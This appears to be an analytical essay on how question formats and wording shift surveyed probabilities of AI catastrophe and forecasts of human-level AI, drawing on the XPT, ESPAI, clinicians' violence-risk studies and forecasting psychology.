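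The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways to ask people for small probabilities as one of five topics for future work. In September 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests question formats on events whose true probabilities are known. Some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people's forecasts had been collected, and Karger didn't know whether the result would last.

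### Would experts change their answers too?

The estimates cited in the policy debate come from AI researchers and forecasters, not from college graduates on Prolific. When Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't yet asked researchers or forecasters the follow-up questions.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the wording of a question should affect their answers less. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so they should be less likely to be confused by the difference between percentages and odds.

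Another commenter agreed with both points but replied that they don't settle much. If the public's answers fall by six orders of magnitude, the experts' could fall by four and the superforecasters' by three, and the employee would still have been right. A drop of four orders of magnitude would turn an expert median of 3% into 1 in 330,000. The commenter wondered whether a different questionnaire would have made the widely quoted figure "1 in 50,000" instead of 2%.

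Both the superforecasters and the AI experts in the tournament gave tiny percentages when they thought an event was that unlikely. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and the AI experts' was 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.38%, so they weren't limiting themselves to whole numbers at that date either. Their highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding zeros.

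The graduates also gave small numbers in the percentage format, with a median of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for AI extinction by 2030. Yet their 2% estimate for 2100 fell sharply in the follow-up, which used a different format. Evidently, people who can answer in decimals can still give a very different answer when the format changes.

Seeing earlier estimates may also have raised the percentages people gave. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One commenter suspected that the experts didn't dare to stray far from these figures, and a participant whose own estimate was 22% thought that many people had treated 10% as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go above it. But the superforecasters had the same material and ended up at 0.38%, so if the list was an anchor, it influenced them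 much less than the experts. The experts may simply have agreed with the earlier estimates, since people much like them had made those estimates.

This also weakens the argument from considered views. An expert who has followed the debate about AI risk has seen dozens of estimates, nearly all in percentages. The expert may well give a steadier answer than a graduate on Prolific, but that could be partly because they remember other people's percentages.

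### Clinicians and the bottom of the scale

We have better evidence about experts in a different field. Courts and hospitals often ask psychiatrists and psychologists how likely a patient is to hurt someone, and the answer can determine whether the patient is locked up.

In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), Paul Slovic and John Monahan showed 191 people, mostly students, short descriptions of imaginary mental patients. They asked for the probability that each patient would harm someone else, whether the patient counted as "dangerous", and whether the authorities should use coercion to ensure treatment. The probabilities people gave depended strongly on the response scale. A second study found the same among forensic clinicians, who assess patients for the courts.

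The probabilities correlated with the judgements of dangerousness, and both predicted whether people favoured coercion. People's numbers can therefore reflect their views well enough within one questionnaire but still be useless for a rule such as "detain anyone above 10%", because a different scale would put different patients above that threshold.

Slovic and Monahan later worked with Donald MacGregor on *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), which tested clinicians with summaries of actual cases and compared scales that differed in how finely they divided the low end. Clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the scale gave them more room to distinguish between small probabilities. Instruction in how to make this kind of judgement didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did asking for frequencies, such as 10 patients out of 100, instead of probabilities.

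Clinicians also gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies rather than percentages, but the same number meant more danger. Those who put a patient at 10 out of 100 saw a higher risk than those who put a patient at 10%. Similarly, telling people that a patient's risk was "2 out of 10" worried them much more than telling them it was "20%". Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind. It also fits the scale-distortion account of anchoring, which suggests that the clinicians started with a sense of how dangerous the patient was and then fitted a number to it.

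*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013), the project's archived data, lists response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6% for the surveys of clinicians. These low rates limit what we can conclude about the profession as a whole, but they are no reason to dismiss a difference between scales among the clinicians who did reply.

These results count against the idea that knowing a subject is enough. Forensic clinicians have professional experience of what they were judging, while AI researchers have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes. The studies are weaker evidence about superforecasters, whose skill is in handling probabilities. They also involve a much more common event than extinction, and they provide no evidence that experts' answers would change by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

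### What rounding can and can't explain

The same doubt applies to ESPAI, the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers. Its respondents also answer in percentages, and their median for extinction or something similar has never been below 5%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace discusses the XPT follow-up and gives several reasons for thinking this is unlikely to be a big issue for ESPAI.

A researcher who believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.0001%, but feels the answer should be a whole number, would most obviously choose 0% or 1%. It's hard to see how rounding would lead them to 5%.

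The rounding argument works if the researcher has a number in mind before looking at the answer box. Someone who starts with a feeling, such as "very unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", has no number to round and instead looks for a percentage that sounds very unlikely, such as 5%.

Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger retells it, Khan wanted to be an optimist and err on the side of lower risk. Asked if that meant zero, Khan said no, maybe 15%. Khan may really have believed in a 15% chance, but seems to have given the number to sound hopeful, even though it means about a one-in-seven chance that everyone dies.

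Grace also asks whether 10% means less than 2% if 5% really means less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. Many researchers gave such numbers, and it would be odd if they were all confused attempts to write something minuscule. It would be just as odd if what researchers really believed split into a large group above 10% and a large group near zero, with almost nobody around 5%.

The high answers set a minimum for the mean. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so the mean would be at least 3.8% even if every other respondent had meant zero. They don't limit the median in this way, because 38% is less than half. If everyone who answered 5% or less had really meant one in a million, the median would be tiny.

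A survey of the US public by the research organisation Rethink Priorities shows a similar spread. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, while the median was around 15%. Some of the people who answered 1% might have given a much smaller number if the survey had made that easy, but this can't explain the median of 15%.

So the high answers rule out the theory that only people near the bottom of the scale misreport their views, but everyone's numbers could still be too high, including those of people who say 50%. Grace finds this implausible, but the format experiments in the previous section shifted answers in roughly this way, with the estimates for nearly every disease moving up or down together. The graduates' results are also a problem for the argument from high answers. Half of them gave 5% or more for human extinction in the first survey,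 so by the same reasoning their median should have been hard to shift.

Grace also says that the follow-up had, to her knowledge, happened only once, and that the result was extreme and surprising. That's a fair description of the result's size, but its direction is less surprising, given that the "1 in x" studies and the clinicians' scales both show that format strongly affects judged risk.

### Do people lower their estimates when they think more?

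In ESPAI, people who had thought a lot about AI risk gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had thought about it less. Respondents who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace would expect much lower numbers from people who had thought a lot about the subject if a few examples of rare events were enough to bring people down permanently from 5% to one in millions, because anyone who thinks about AI risk for long enough will come across other unlikely events and have a chance to compare.

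This is good evidence that thinking about AI doesn't usually lead people to an estimate of one in 30 million. But ESPAI compares different people, and those who worry about AI may spend more time thinking about it. About 10% of respondents put themselves in the most engaged group, for whom the subject was "a particular interest". If reflection lowers people's estimates, and worried people reflect more, the two effects could cancel out, and the groups would give similar estimates.

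The XPT comes close to showing how the same people's estimates change as they think more. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 6% when they first answered in private, and 3% at the end of the tournament, after months of argument. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts only halved their estimate, while a fall of six orders of magnitude would have meant halving it about 20 times.

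Even this comparison has problems. According to a commenter who had gone through the report, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger warns that news about AI during the tournament may have affected the answers. Roughly 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. These experts weren't a random sample of people who know about AI, so they may have been unusually settled in their views.

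A later project by the institute brought together 22 people. Those concerned about AI started with estimates of about 25%, and the sceptics started at about 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger reports that they came to understand each other's arguments but hardly moved closer together. Here too, the concerned group's estimates didn't fall to one in a million, though the organisers had picked people because they disagreed.

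More thought may not test the numbers in any case. Karger and colleagues suggest that the XPT's participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that their forecasts would never be checked. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. Someone who reasons this way for 100 hours could become more confident in 20% without ever asking whether 20% was a sensible starting point.

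Another gap in Grace's argument, which she allows for, is that people may not have "stayed with the lower numbers". A graduate might write 1 in 30 million on a form that asks for X in "1 in X", go back to 2% the next time somebody asks for a percentage, and see no conflict between the two. In that case long reflection wouldn't reveal the effect, because most discussion of AI risk uses percentages.

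### Are the lower answers better?

Grace's last reply is that even if the effect turned out to be common among highly numerate people, someone would still have to show that the lower answers are more reliable than the standard ones. This is right. People who cite the follow-up to dismiss ESPAI tend to rely on that assumption, but the follow-up gives as much reason to distrust an answer of 1 in 30 million as one of 2%.

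Grace's reply defends ESPAI against the charge that its numbers are too high, but it gives no reason to think that either 5% or 2% is about right. Someone who wants to use 5% in a calculation needs such a reason.

Reference events can help when there's a right answer. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then said that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure was around 1 in 50,000. The reference event raised the estimate because Rodriguez had some idea of how the two risks compared. Karger added that nobody knew whether reference events helped on average.

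The risk-ladder studies give the follow-up's format some support, since comparison risks reduced gross overestimates of rare hazards. But if the comparison risks had helped people express their real views, people's estimates should have agreed better with their ratings of the same hazards on other scales. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* found no evidence that they did. The comparison risks seem to have encouraged people to use more of the scale without making them any better at placing hazards on it.

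Applying this result to AI is also circular. A method that lowers people's estimates will look accurate in tests on lightning and bee stings, because those events are rare and people overestimate them. It would make estimates worse for an event that was more likely than people thought. We can't tell whether the lower answers about AI are an improvement without already knowing whether an AI catastrophe is rare, which is what the survey was supposed to find out.

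The extinction rate of mammals gives a rough check on estimates of human extinction from all causes. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1-in-13,000 chance of dying out in the 78 years between the XPT and 2100. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk should be lower. But the graduates' second answer, 1 in 15 million, is more than 1,000 times lower than the mammal rate, even though it is meant to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI too.

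## Does asking for a year give a different forecast from asking for a probability?

The XPT follow-up changed only the notation in which the graduates gave probabilities. ESPAI tests a more basic change, which is whether researchers name a date and ask for the chance that something will have happened by then, or name the chance and ask for the date. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers either way.

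The survey's best-known question of this kind is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, and consider whether HLMI is feasible rather than whether anyone uses it. A random half estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years format). The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format).

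In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years ahead for the half asked in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years ahead for the half asked in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. As of October 2025, AI Impacts had not published the 2024 results.

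The 17-year gap between formats is larger than any change in HLMI dates from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined 50% date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that move and separately warns that different framings produce substantially different results. Switching formats between the two surveys could have hidden the move or more than doubled it. Grace and colleagues found that the move was statistically significant among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

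### Six answers on one curve

The figures of 17 and 34 years depend on how the researchers fitted and averaged the curves, so it helps to look at what people typed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answer to each of the six HLMI questions. Here they are in order of date, as they would appear from left to right on a graph:

| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI by then | What respondents supplied |
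|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | the year |
| 10 | 10% | the probability |
| 20 | 50% | the year |
| 20 | 30% | the probability |
| 40 | 50% | the probability |
| 50 | 90% | the year |

The two answers at 20 years contradict each other, since the chance of HLMI by then can't be both 50% and 30%. The other points don't strictly conflict, but a curve through them would have a strange shape. It would stay flat between years 5 and 10, as if HLMI couldn't arrive then, reach 50% in year 20, stay flat again until year 40, and then climb 40 percentage points in ten years.

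The median year and the median probability should agree. If half the respondents think the chance of HLMI will reach 50% within 20 years, then half of them must give it at least a 50% chance at 20 years, so the median probability at that date is 50%. Adamczewski notes that taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same curve. This isn't true of means. A few people typed enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for the 50% date to 1,310 years.

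We can draw straight lines between the fixed-probabilities group's three points and read off the chances they imply for the dates the other group saw:

| Years ahead | Fixed-years group | Implied by fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of two to just over three in odds. That is a large difference for anyone planning around HLMI, but far smaller than the factor of 600,000 between the graduates' two estimates of extinction caused by AI.

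The same thing happens with nearer milestones. ESPAI asked when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median person in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people in the fixed-probabilities format put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. A typical fixed-years answer would therefore have looked unusually sceptical among the fixed-probabilities answers.

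This also affects comparisons with older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked for the date of HLMI only in the fixed-probabilities format. The median 50% date was 2040. ESPAI's raw median in the same format was 20 years, or 2043, which is three years later. Using ESPAI's combined date of 2047 instead would make experts seem to have become seven years more cautious. Even the same-format comparison is loose, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than doing every task better.

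### Do the listed numbers pull the answers?

People clearly weren't just copying the numbers they were shown, though anchoring is an obvious explanation to consider. The fixed-years group saw the numbers 10, 20 and 40, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%, which look suspiciously similar. But another ESPAI question asked about when every occupation could be automated, which the survey calls full automation of labor (FAOL). That question listed 10, 20 and 50 years, and the median answers were much lower, at 0%, 2% and 10%.

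The list could still influence answers more subtly, by suggesting what time span the researchers consider reasonable. Someone who expects HLMI in five years may wonder why the questions go up to 40. ESPAI can't test this because everyone who answered about HLMI in the fixed-years format saw the same three dates. The HLMI question stops at 40 years while the others go to 50 only because the researchers kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency.

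Another possibility is that people spread their probability too evenly over whatever options they see. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They argued that people start by giving every option an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one option into two therefore tends to raise the total probability people give it. In their five studies, the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

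The three dates in the HLMI question divide the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. Giving each period an equal chance would mean answering 25% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 75% by year 40. The fixed-years group answered 10%, 30% and 50%, all lower. If their answers were biased towards equal chances, the probabilities they really believed must have been even lower, and the gap between the two question formats would have been wider without the bias.

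The fixed-probabilities group's answers imply 23%, 50% and 77%, almost exactly what equal chances would give. So if those answers reflect what researchers believe, partition dependence would have barely changed the fixed-years answers. It could have lowered them only if researchers expected HLMI sooner than either group reported.

Partition dependence explains the retail salesperson result better. Most people expected machines to do that job fairly soon, so a pull toward equal chances would have lowered their probabilities and made the dates look later. But the fixed-years format gives later dates for both near and distant milestones, so partition dependence can't be the general explanation if it shifts the two in opposite directions.

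Fox and Clemen's explanation also works best when people see the periods as separate categories, but ESPAI asks for the total chance by each date. A few respondents seem to have misread the question. Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 people whose probabilities fell as the dates got later, and seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if dividing it among the dates.

### Ninety percent sure

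The fixed-probabilities format could also be at fault, because people find it hard to give a number they are 90% sure about. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen studied this in five experiments in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005). They asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer to a general knowledge question. When people instead stated their confidence in such ranges, it could be 50% or less, and the ranges contained the right answer even less often. People also gave ranges of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence. They seemed to choose a range that felt informative and pay little attention to the percentage.

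The HLMI answers follow a similar pattern at high probabilities. The fixed-probabilities group gave 50 years for a 90% chance of HLMI. The fixed-years group gave a 50% chance at 40 years, and their answers were rising by about one percentage point a year, so they might have given 60% at 50 years.

Ranges that are too narrow should put the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. But the fixed-probabilities group put its 10% date five years away, while the fixed-years group gave a 10% probability at ten years. The fixed-probabilities group's 50% and 90% dates were also earlier. Narrow ranges may have contributed to the gap at 90%, but something else must explain the gaps at 10% and 50%.

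### A year for something that may never happen

Asking for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 90% assumes that it will reach 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI can't answer with any year. We can write that person's forecast as:

chance by year t = p × G(t)

Here p is the chance that the event ever happens, and G(t) is the chance that it has happened by year t, given that it ever happens. As t increases, G(t) rises towards 100%, so the overall forecast, p × G(t), rises towards p but never exceeds it. If p is 80%, a forecaster can name a year by which the event has a 10% or 50% chance of having happened, but no year by which that chance is 90%.

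A respondent who wants to be helpful may ignore p and answer as if HLMI were certain to arrive eventually, which affects all three answers. The year they give for 50% is the year when G(t) reaches 50%. If p is 80%, their real probability of HLMI by that year is 40%. In the fixed-years format, someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can give lower probabilities.

This could account for most of the HLMI gap if the fixed-probabilities group ignored the possibility of never and the fixed-years group didn't. At 20 years, the groups' figures were 50% and 30%, which would match if p, the chance that HLMI is ever feasible, were 60%. At 40 years, they were 77% and 50%, which would match if p were about 65%. The figures at 10 years would need a p of 43%, but the 23% there is only a reading from a straight line. So the two groups could nearly agree if the typical researcher put p at 60% to 65%,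 but ESPAI didn't include that question.

The same explanation fails for the retail salesperson. The median answer in the fixed-years format was a 90% chance that machines could do the job within 50 years, which leaves at most a 10% chance that they never could. Ignoring a chance that small can't move the dates by much. Yet the gap between the two formats was large, and well over 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put their 90% date less than 50 years away.

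There is some direct evidence that people name years for things they doubt will happen. Müller and Bostrom asked in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, with a box marked "never" next to each question. Of 170 respondents, two ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%, so about one in six didn't think the chance would ever reach 90%.

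ESPAI has no "never" box. People who think a milestone will never reach a given probability have to type "never" or "infinity" in a number field, and the researchers count that answer as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, so at most 0.46% of the group, or about four of some 850 people, can have given that answer. The surveys took place ten years apart, with different respondents and different definitions of HLMI, so the box can't explain all of the difference between 16.5% and 0.46%. But ESPAI's definition was more demanding, which should have led more people to say never.

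Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Later in the survey, only seven people said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, so at least 23 of the 30 must have either named a year by which it would reach 50% or skipped the question. If most of them named a year, they did so even though they could have ticked "never".

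The median forecast also depends on how researchers treat "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages and reported a median of 2075 for the 90% date. If the other 142 people all gave a year, 2075 is the middle of their answers. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would move the median to about 60% of the way through those 142 answers, ordered from earliest to latest. The published date is therefore too early as a summary of the whole sample, though their figures don't show by how much.

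### Starting from zero

People may start at zero and work upwards, stopping too soon at the first number that seems acceptable. This could explain the results for both HLMI and the salesperson. In the fixed-probabilities format, zero means today, so stopping too soon gives an early date. In the fixed-years format, zero means no chance, so stopping too soon gives a low probability, which implies a late date. This is Tversky and Kahneman's original account of anchoring, with the respondent supplying the anchor.

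This explanation also has problems. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* looked for this kind of movement away from an anchor and didn't find it. In ESPAI, more than a quarter of the fixed-years group gave the retail salesperson a 100% chance within 50 years, so many respondents were willing to give high probabilities.

A survey could test whether people start at zero and adjust too little by asking some respondents for the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible within 20 years. Someone who starts at zero and stops too soon would understate that chance, which implies an earlier date. If this wording produced earlier dates in the fixed-years format, the starting point would be the likely cause of the low probabilities people give with the original wording. If it didn't, people probably have other reasons for giving low probabilities.

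ESPAI doesn't test any of these explanations, because its split sample compares only the two complete formats. Psychologists have tested anchoring, partition dependence and overly narrow ranges, but on other topics. To separate the causes, ESPAI would need to vary the listed years, vary the listed probabilities, and give a "never" box to only some of the fixed-probabilities group. More than 1,700 people answered the HLMI question, which would be enough for several versions.

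### Steadier answers and truer answers

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, and give both equal weight. A 2024 study of forecasts on other topics, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, suggests that fixed probabilities have at least one advantage. In its experiment, 1,147 members of the public made forecasts in five surveys. One question was about the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble on a particular day.

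In the fixed-values format, people divided 100% among five ranges, such as 85 to 90 roubles. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the five exchange rates that they thought the real rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. Everyone used both formats in the first and last surveys.

People who forecast well in the first survey were much more likely to do so again with fixed probabilities than with fixed values. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. The first scores therefore predicted about 34% and 7% of the variation in the last ones (the squares of the correlations). Scores from the three surveys in between predicted 66% of the variation with fixed probabilities and 17% with fixed values.

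Even within one set of six questions, forecasters' performance was more consistent from question to question with fixed probabilities than with fixed values. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when performance is perfectly consistent. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 with fixed probabilities and from 0.06 to 0.56 with fixed values. They recommend the fixed-probabilities format, especially for finding talented forecasters.

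These are measures of reliability, or whether repeated measurements give similar results. They don't measure accuracy, or how close the forecasts are to what happens. If everyone named dates ten years too early, the same forecasters could still rank highest every time. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats with different formulas, so we can't tell from their poster which format produced better forecasts.

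Part of the difference in reliability may come from the scoring. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that when a quantity turned out about as expected, the fixed-values scores fell within a narrow range, which makes good and bad forecasters hard to tell apart. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had put a lot of probability on an extreme range could get a perfect score.

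Confusion could also have made the fixed-probabilities scores look more reliable. Some people gave impossible answers in that format, such as a higher exchange rate for 25% than for 50%. If the same people misunderstood the format every time, they would score badly every time, which would raise the correlation even if no one was good at forecasting. Zhu and colleagues recommend the format but say the questions and interface need to be easier to understand, so that people make fewer errors.

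The rouble experiment also provides little evidence about how well the fixed-probabilities format works for events that might never happen, which suit it least. The dollar was certain to have some price in roubles on 31 May 2024, so every percentage had a matching exchange rate. HLMI might never arrive, so some percentages may have no matching year.

ESPAI's own forecasts will eventually allow a direct test, as AI achieves some of the 39 tasks and misses the expected dates for others. Researchers could check which group's 50% dates were met about half the time. But if progress turns out faster than both groups expected, the fixed-probabilities group will look more accurate simply because its dates were earlier. The result would be useful for forecasts of AI capabilities, but it wouldn't show that the format makes people better at judging events that may not happen at all.

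### Catastrophe comes in only one format

In 2023, ESPAI used both formats only for questions about when AI will be able to do things, which covered tasks, occupations and HLMI. All three versions of its question about human extinction asked for a probability, and the XPT and LEAP also asked for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date. There appears to be no published test of whether asking for a year changes forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

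The gap can still affect estimates of catastrophe indirectly. ESPAI asks people how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome is, assuming that HLMI will exist. The median answer in 2023 was 5%. To estimate the chance that humanity will build HLMI within 20 years and that such an outcome will follow, an analyst might multiply the 5% by the chance of HLMI by then. This gives 1.5% with the fixed-years group's 30%, and 2.5% with the fixed-probabilities group's 50%. Multiplying medians is crude, but the difference comes entirely from the format of the HLMI question, which doesn't mention catastrophe.

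If the HLMI effect carried over to catastrophe, the usual questions, which ask for a probability, would produce lower numbers than questions that ask for a year. Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the XPT follow-up, where the standard format produced the higher numbers. There is good reason to doubt that the effect carries over, though, because part of the HLMI gap may come from people treating HLMI as inevitable when asked for a year, and few AI researchers think extinction is inevitable.

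Asking for a year would work badly for extinction risk. Suppose ESPAI respondents had to name the year by which the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment would reach 10%. When asked for a probability with no deadline, 53% of researchers put the total chance below 10%. They would all have to answer "never", so the median answer would be "never". Prompts for 50% and 90% would produce even more such answers.

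Without a "never" option, these people would have to skip the question or make up a year. If the survey offered the option but the researchers left out the "never" answers, as Müller and Bostrom did for HLMI, the published date would describe only the 47% who were most worried. A journalist could then report that experts expect a 10% chance of extinction by some year, even though most of those surveyed don't expect the chance ever to get that high.

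Lower prompts, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, would let more people name a year. They would also indicate to respondents which probabilities the researchers considered reasonable, much as the list of rare events did in the XPT follow-up. A survey that used these prompts might well get different forecasts from one that used 1%, 5% and 10%.

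## How much does the description of the event change the answer?

ESPAI's three questions about human extinction all ask for a probability, so they share a format and differ only in the event they describe. Each contains the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and names a cause, and one adds a deadline. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wordings, medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the sample sizes:

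| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

### A part that seems more likely than the whole

The control question had a median twice as high as the general question, even though it describes a narrower event. If people lose control of an advanced AI and it wipes out humanity, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The general question also covers cases in which nobody loses control, such as terrorists using an AI they control to design a plague. The event in the control question therefore can't be more likely than the event in the general question, which includes it.

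No individual researcher broke this rule, because each saw only one version. But random assignment should give the groups similar beliefs, so their typical answers should follow the rule too. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys. The 2022 survey, with only about 150 people per version, produced the same two medians, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

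The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect. In 2023, 47% of people answered at least 10% to the general question, and 51.4% did so for the control question. Because so many people choose round numbers like 5% and 10%, a shift of about four percentage points across the halfway mark was enough to move the median from one to the other.

Perhaps the control question made a catastrophe easier to imagine by giving people a reason it might happen. Some may also have misread it as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI. ESPAI didn't ask people how they understood the question, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

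The result complicates an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace reasons that if researchers see a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, they presumably see at least a 5% chance for all time, so their median estimate of the general risk is 5% or more. This holds for anyone with consistent beliefs. But the same reasoning, applied to the control question, would put the general risk at 10% or more, and the people who answered the general question gave a median of 5%. That median still directly supports Grace's "at least 5%", but we can't reliably infer a group's answer about a broad event from its answers about a narrower one.

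### A hundred years or for ever

Adding a 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. The share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, so the deadline probably made a small difference.

This could be reasonable. If the danger begins when machines can outperform people at everything, and that happens in the next few decades, most of the risk may fall within the next 100 years. ESPAI's combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, which would leave more than 70 of those years for things to go wrong.

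It could also mean that many people answered a vaguer question, such as "how worried are you about AI?", and paid little attention to the dates. A survey could test this by giving random groups deadlines of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 years. If people are thinking about the dates, the 10-year group should give much lower answers than the 100-year group. Comparing only a 100-year deadline with no deadline would produce roughly the same result under either explanation.

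### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Nearly everyone in ESPAI answered another question about extreme outcomes, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Grace and colleagues note that this median is close to those of the three extinction questions. They suggest that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind. But the mean across the three extinction questions was about 16.6%, almost twice the 9% mean for "extremely bad", though largely the same people answered. We would expect the opposite, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment. That question also assumes that HLMI exists, which should,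 if anything, raise the estimate.

Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the available options, would produce a gap in this direction. Someone with no idea what will happen might say 50% when asked whether AI will cause extinction, but only 20% when extinction is one of five outcomes. People also have to weigh the bad outcomes against the good ones when their answers must add up to 100%. Question order may matter too, since the three extinction questions came at the end of the survey.

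The choice of question also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the mean estimate for the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues make the effect of question wording clear in the abstract of the journal version of their paper. They report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, "depending on how we asked".

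### Every task or every occupation

The description makes a much bigger difference to ESPAI's forecasts of AI progress. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *task* (HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* (FAOL). The combined forecasts were:

| | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
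| Every task (HLMI) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the survey's forecast for FAOL was 69 years later. That compares with a 17-year difference between the HLMI forecasts from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities question formats.

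The gap between estimates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears even within a single question format. People in the fixed-years format gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL within 20 years. The odds differ by a factor of about 21. For HLMI by the same date, the odds from the two formats differed by a factor of about 2.3.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. They suggest several possible reasons. The first is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or an economic collapse would have had to leave it out of their HLMI forecasts but could have included it in their FAOL forecasts.

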